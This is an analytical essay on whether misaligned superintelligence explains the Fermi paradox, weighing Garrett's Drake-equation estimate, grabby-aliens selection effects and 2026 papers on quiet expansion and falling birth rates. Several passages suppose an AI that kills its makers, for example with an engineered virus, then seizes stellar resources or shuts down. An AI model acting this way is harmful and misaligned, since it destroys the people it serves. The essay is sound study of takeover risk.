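A danger ahead of us could be the Great Filter only if it stopped nearly every civilisation. In *Where Are They?*, Bostrom (2008) rules out asteroids because some civilisations would escape them, and a single expanding one could fill the galaxy within a few tens of millions of years. A better candidate is a technology that virtually every civilisation discovers and that destroys nearly all of them. Bostrom's list of dangers includes a superintelligence with destructive goals.

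In *Beware future filters*, Hanson (2010) measures the filter in powers of ten. We can see more than 10²⁰ old stars, none of which has produced a visible interstellar civilisation, so the filter covers at least twenty powers of ten. If even a tenth of it lies ahead of us, that is two powers of ten, and our chance of expanding is less than 1 per cent. If a third of species destroy themselves with misaligned AI, as Soares guesses, that accounts for less than a fifth of one power of ten, so misaligned AI could destroy a great many civilisations and still explain almost none of the filter.

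Alignment failures could explain most of the sky's apparent emptiness only if practically every civilisation, including those that saw the danger coming, failed to solve the problem. A commenter under *AI as a resolution to the Fermi paradox* suggests how that might happen. A complicated and persuasive proof that a certain design is safe might convince most researchers on every planet, yet contain the same well-hidden flaw everywhere. This is possible, but nobody has given a reason to expect it.

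### A civilisation that lasts two centuries

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), the astronomer Michael Garrett makes the fullest case that AI is the filter. He argues that AI develops much faster than the ability to live on other planets, because AI depends mostly on computing and data, whereas space travel is limited by energy, materials and a harsh environment. Superintelligence might be a few decades away, but a self-sustaining settlement on another planet could take centuries. A species would therefore face the danger while all its members still lived in one place. Garrett expects this to be the usual pattern, and infers that a civilisation lasts only 100 to 200 years after it begins to send radio signals.

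He puts this lifetime, L, into the Drake equation:

N = R\* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_t × L

N is the number of civilisations in the galaxy that are sending radio signals at any one time. The first three terms are the rate at which stars form, the share of stars with planets, and the number of suitable planets in each system. Together they come to about 0.1 a year. The next three are the shares of those planets that go on to develop life, then intelligence, then technology, and Garrett sets their product at 0.1 as well. That leaves

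N ≈ 0.01 × L

so a lifetime of 100 to 200 years gives one or two civilisations in the whole galaxy. Radio telescopes examine only a small part of the sky at a time, so they would very probably miss them.

Most of these inputs are assumptions. Garrett assumes that other technical civilisations arise in the Milky Way and that superintelligence is a natural stage in their development, so his argument can't be evidence for either. He describes 0.1 for the biological terms as highly optimistic and notes that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. The lifetime comes from a forecast about humans. Different inputs would fit the silence just as well. If the biological terms came to one in a million and civilisations lasted a million years, N would be 0.1, and we would probably be alone even if AI had never killed anyone.

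The optimistic inputs also imply that a new civilisation appears in our galaxy about once a century, which makes a hundred million over ten billion years. For an even chance that none of them ever spread, each would need less than a 1 in 140 million chance of spreading. Garrett's equation gives the number of civilisations transmitting at any one time, but it is harder to explain why none of the earlier ones left anything behind.

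### Machines that outlive their makers

Garrett describes two ways for a civilisation to die. In one, rival states give AI control of their weapons before it becomes superintelligent, and a nuclear war destroys people and machines together. The civilisation would fall silent, but not because it had failed to align a superintelligence. In the other, a superintelligence decides that its makers are a nuisance and kills them, perhaps with an engineered virus. The superintelligence would survive, and Garrett himself says a civilisation of machines would be especially well suited to space travel and could spread throughout the galaxy.

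A misaligned AI that destroys its makers and then takes over other stars for raw materials is itself expanding, lasting life, which is what we don't see. This is the main objection to treating misaligned AI as the filter. Hanson once made it in a parenthesis, and the online essay *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI") develops it. The objection also weakens Garrett's proposed remedy of settling other planets, since a machine that travels better than its makers could follow them.

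Whether silence says anything about alignment therefore depends on which civilisations expand. Let f be the share of civilisations that fail at alignment, a the chance that a failure expands visibly, and b the chance that a success does. Then:

chance that a civilisation stays unseen = 1 − (f × a) − ((1 − f) × b)

If a and b are equal, f drops out and the chance is 1 − a. Suppose we initially think it equally likely that 1 civilisation in 10 fails and that 9 in 10 do. Suppose also that any civilisation of the kind that expands has a 50 per cent chance of doing so. The table gives the probability we should assign to the higher failure rate after seeing nothing in the sky.

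| Which civilisations expand | If one nearby civilisation has built a superintelligence | If ten have |
|---|---|---|
| Failures and successes alike | 50% | 50% |
| Only successes | 63% | 99.6% |
| Only failures | 37% | 0.4% |

In the first row, silence does not change our estimate. In the second, it is strong evidence that most civilisations fail, and in the third it is equally strong evidence that most succeed.

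The table assumes that we know how many civilisations there have been, which we don't. If we had thought ten civilisations and none equally likely, our confidence in the higher failure rate would rise only from 50 to about 61 per cent, even with silent failures, because an empty neighbourhood would also explain the silence. If failures and successes expand alike, silence should make us almost certain that there were no civilisations. *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard* similarly concludes that, since AI could easily colonise the universe, whatever stops civilisations must stop them before they build it.

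### Machines that stop

The second row of the table requires machines that destroy their makers and then do nothing anyone could see. A commenter under *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* describes a machine told to keep everyone on Earth as happy as possible for as long as the Sun lasts. It stimulates the pleasure centres of their brains, finds a way to blow up the Sun, and shuts down with its task complete. Another commenter replies that a machine trying to make success as likely as possible would not shut down. It could send out probes with little effort and use the resources they gathered to make sure that the Sun was really gone and that nobody was repairing it.

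A machine would therefore stop only if its goal had a definite end and being fairly sure of having reached it was enough. Some machines might well be like this. But if a hundred civilisations had died this way and each machine had a 90 per cent chance of stopping, the chance that all hundred stopped would be about 1 in 38,000. For the sky to look empty, civilisations that succeeded at alignment would also have to be very rare or very quiet.

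*Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* disputes a broader version of the idea, from the astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio. They suggest that machine successors will not have gone through natural selection and so "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all". This resembles Zador and LeCun's argument about primates and faces the same objection, instrumental convergence. It also shows only that machines might not expand, whereas practically all of them would have to stay put to explain the silence. Hanson pointed out in 1998 that crabgrass has no ambition to colonise anything, yet the varieties that happened to spread are the ones that now cover the ground.

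### Why the sky could look empty either way

The objection assumes that we would see an expanding machine civilisation if there were one. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) gives a reason to doubt this. The paper starts from the idea that humans seem to have arrived early. In the hard-steps model, advanced life is more likely to appear on long-lived planets, and 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, some about two thousand times longer. The paper calculates that more than 99 per cent of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than fifty billion years.

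They explain our early arrival by a deadline. In their model, some civilisations expand in every direction at a common speed, visibly change the space they occupy, prevent new civilisations like ours from arising inside it, and stop only when they meet one another. Once they have filled the universe, nobody new can appear in empty space, so anyone who does must appear early. The model has three adjustable numbers:

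1. The power n, which sets how steeply the chance of a new civilisation rises with time. They estimate it from the history of life on Earth, with 6 as a middle value.
2. The rate at which expanding civilisations begin. They estimate it by treating our own date as typical of the dates when such civilisations start.
3. The speed of expansion. They estimate it from the fact that we see none.

"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that expanding civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and that our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

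Half the universe could be occupied without our seeing it if the occupiers travel nearly as fast as their own light. Suppose that a civilisation begins to expand D light years away and moves at a fraction s of the speed of light. Leaving aside the expansion of the universe, its light takes D years to reach us and its frontier takes D/s years, so

years in which we could see it coming = D × (1/s − 1)

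We could see a civilisation that started a billion light years away for a billion years before it reached us if it travelled at half the speed of light, for 111 million years at nine-tenths, and for only ten million at 99 per cent. Its light would not have reached us before this period, and nobody like us would be here to look afterwards. An observer whose planet nobody has yet reached is therefore likely to find the sky empty, however many civilisations there are. *Once we can see them, it's too late*, Aaronson's blog post explaining the model, takes its title from this selection effect.

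This reasoning applies whether the expanding machines are carrying out their makers' wishes or killed their makers long ago. In both cases, the only people who can wonder about the expansion are those it has not reached. We could therefore see an empty sky whether nearly every civilisation failed at alignment or nearly every one succeeded.

The selection effect does not remove all the evidence, however. One participant in the discussion of *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* pointed out that if fast-expanding civilisations were common, they would have filled most of the available space long ago, and most observers with empty skies would have lived much earlier than we do. When we live therefore limits how common such civilisations can be. Hanson and colleagues use the same evidence to estimate how often they begin. It bears on how many civilisations expand, whatever goals their machines have.

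The model is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the galaxy is full of short-lived civilisations. On the middle estimate, if quiet civilisations each lasted a million years, there would have to be more than ten million of them for every expanding one before we could expect even one to be active in our galaxy now. Shorter lifetimes require a higher ratio, about a hundred billion to one for Garrett's lifetime of 100 years. At such ratios, almost no civilisation would ever expand, and humans would have little reason to hope to be an exception.

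All these figures depend on the hard steps, which Mills and colleagues think may not exist, and on expansion being easy to see. If occupied regions look only slightly different from empty ones, we cannot infer that the frontiers move fast. Hanson and colleagues suggest that astronomers could then look for faint circular borders in the sky.

### Quiet expansion and falling populations

Two papers from 2026 offer other explanations of the silence. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, accepts that AI makes expansion cheap. Launching a ten-kilogram probe at 1 per cent of the speed of light takes about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, roughly half a day's output from a large power station, and such probes could cross the galaxy in about ten million years. Once machines can run industry in space without help from home, Ivliev thinks at least some civilisations will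 send out probes as a form of insurance. The condition is

pV > c

where p is the chance of a disaster that would destroy a civilisation confined to one place, V is the value it puts on its own survival and knowledge, and c is the cost of the probes. But Ivliev expects careful machines to expand quietly, with small probes that hibernate for long periods, avoid living planets and give off little waste heat. A survey that searched for galaxies glowing with the waste heat of vast industries found no obvious cases, which counts against loud expansion but not against this kind.

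Ivliev's argument depends less on quietness than the title suggests. Ivliev also holds that even quiet probes should have reached the Solar System by now if an old civilisation had sent them, and concludes that no such civilisation arose close enough. That absence would then explain the silence. Ivliev rejects the idea that every civilisation would refuse to expand, because civilisations have different values and one exception is enough. The same reasoning counts against the idea that every civilisation would expand quietly. A misaligned machine trying to acquire as much matter as possible would be a likely exception. Ivliev presents no new data and describes the paper's main steps as incremental.

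In *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, Dougan (2026) proposes that civilisations die out because they stop having enough children. Dougan fits a curve to past birth rates and extends it until women have about 1.35 children each. Each generation would then be about 64 per cent as large as the one before, and only ten thousand people would remain after some thirty generations, around the year 3000. Dougan expects the same to happen to aliens, because any technological species will have few predators, good medicine, contraception and more appealing things to do than raise young.

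This argument extends a few decades of human data over a thousand years and then to every other species, and it ignores the chance that selection will reverse the fall in births. The decline is also too slow to act as a filter before AI does, since Dougan's main forecast still has a billion people alive in 2300, which leaves nearly three centuries to build a superintelligence.

Dougan asks why we don't see the machines of vanished species colonising the galaxy, and answers that machines never become conscious and so stop working when their makers are gone. Dougan's evidence is that we don't see any such machines, which is circular because the claim about consciousness is meant to explain why we don't see them. A machine also wouldn't need to be conscious to outlast its makers, since one that makes paper clips could spread from star to star without feeling anything.

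### What a discovery could tell us

We would learn little about alignment directly from finding simple life. Bostrom hopes that Mars is sterile, because life that had begun there independently would be evidence that life begins easily, and so make it more likely that the filter lies ahead. But we could not conclude that the danger ahead was a machine without knowing whether civilisations that fail at alignment expand.

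A signal from a civilisation that had used radio for a million years would be more useful than silence. It would make Garrett's claim that almost all civilisations collapse within two centuries look much weaker. We would still not know whether the senders had aligned a superintelligence, declined to build one, or been replaced by one.

Old alien machines might be in our own solar system. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, suggests looking on the Moon, where a visiting probe could have built nuclear reactors from local materials. These would have left unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium or barium. Ellery also imagines that a probe might have buried a gift, in exchange for the resources it used, for whoever later became able to dig it up. Traces of mining on asteroids would be harder to recognise, because natural processes can leave similar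 marks. A reactor site would prove that somebody's machines had spread, but we could learn what had become of their makers only from a probe that carried some record of them.

The most informative discovery would be a machine civilisation whose makers we could also learn about. If the makers were alive and the machines were doing what their makers wanted, we would know that alignment can succeed for a species other than ours. If the makers were gone, that would suggest alignment had failed but wouldn't prove it, since they might have died out because they had too few children, as Dougan expects, or copied themselves into the machines. To tell, we would need to know what the makers had wanted and whether the machines had taken over before or after the makers disappeared.

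Even several such discoveries would be a biased sample, because we can find only civilisations that left detectable traces. Suppose that a third of civilisations are destroyed by their own machines, and that those machines are twice as likely to expand as the civilisations that succeed. Half of the machine civilisations we found would then have destroyed their makers, and simply counting them would lead us to overestimate the danger. If the machines that destroyed their makers usually shut themselves down, we would find mostly successes and underestimate the danger. To correct for this, astronomers would also need to find the planets where a machine had finished its work and stopped, which would be the hardest to notice.
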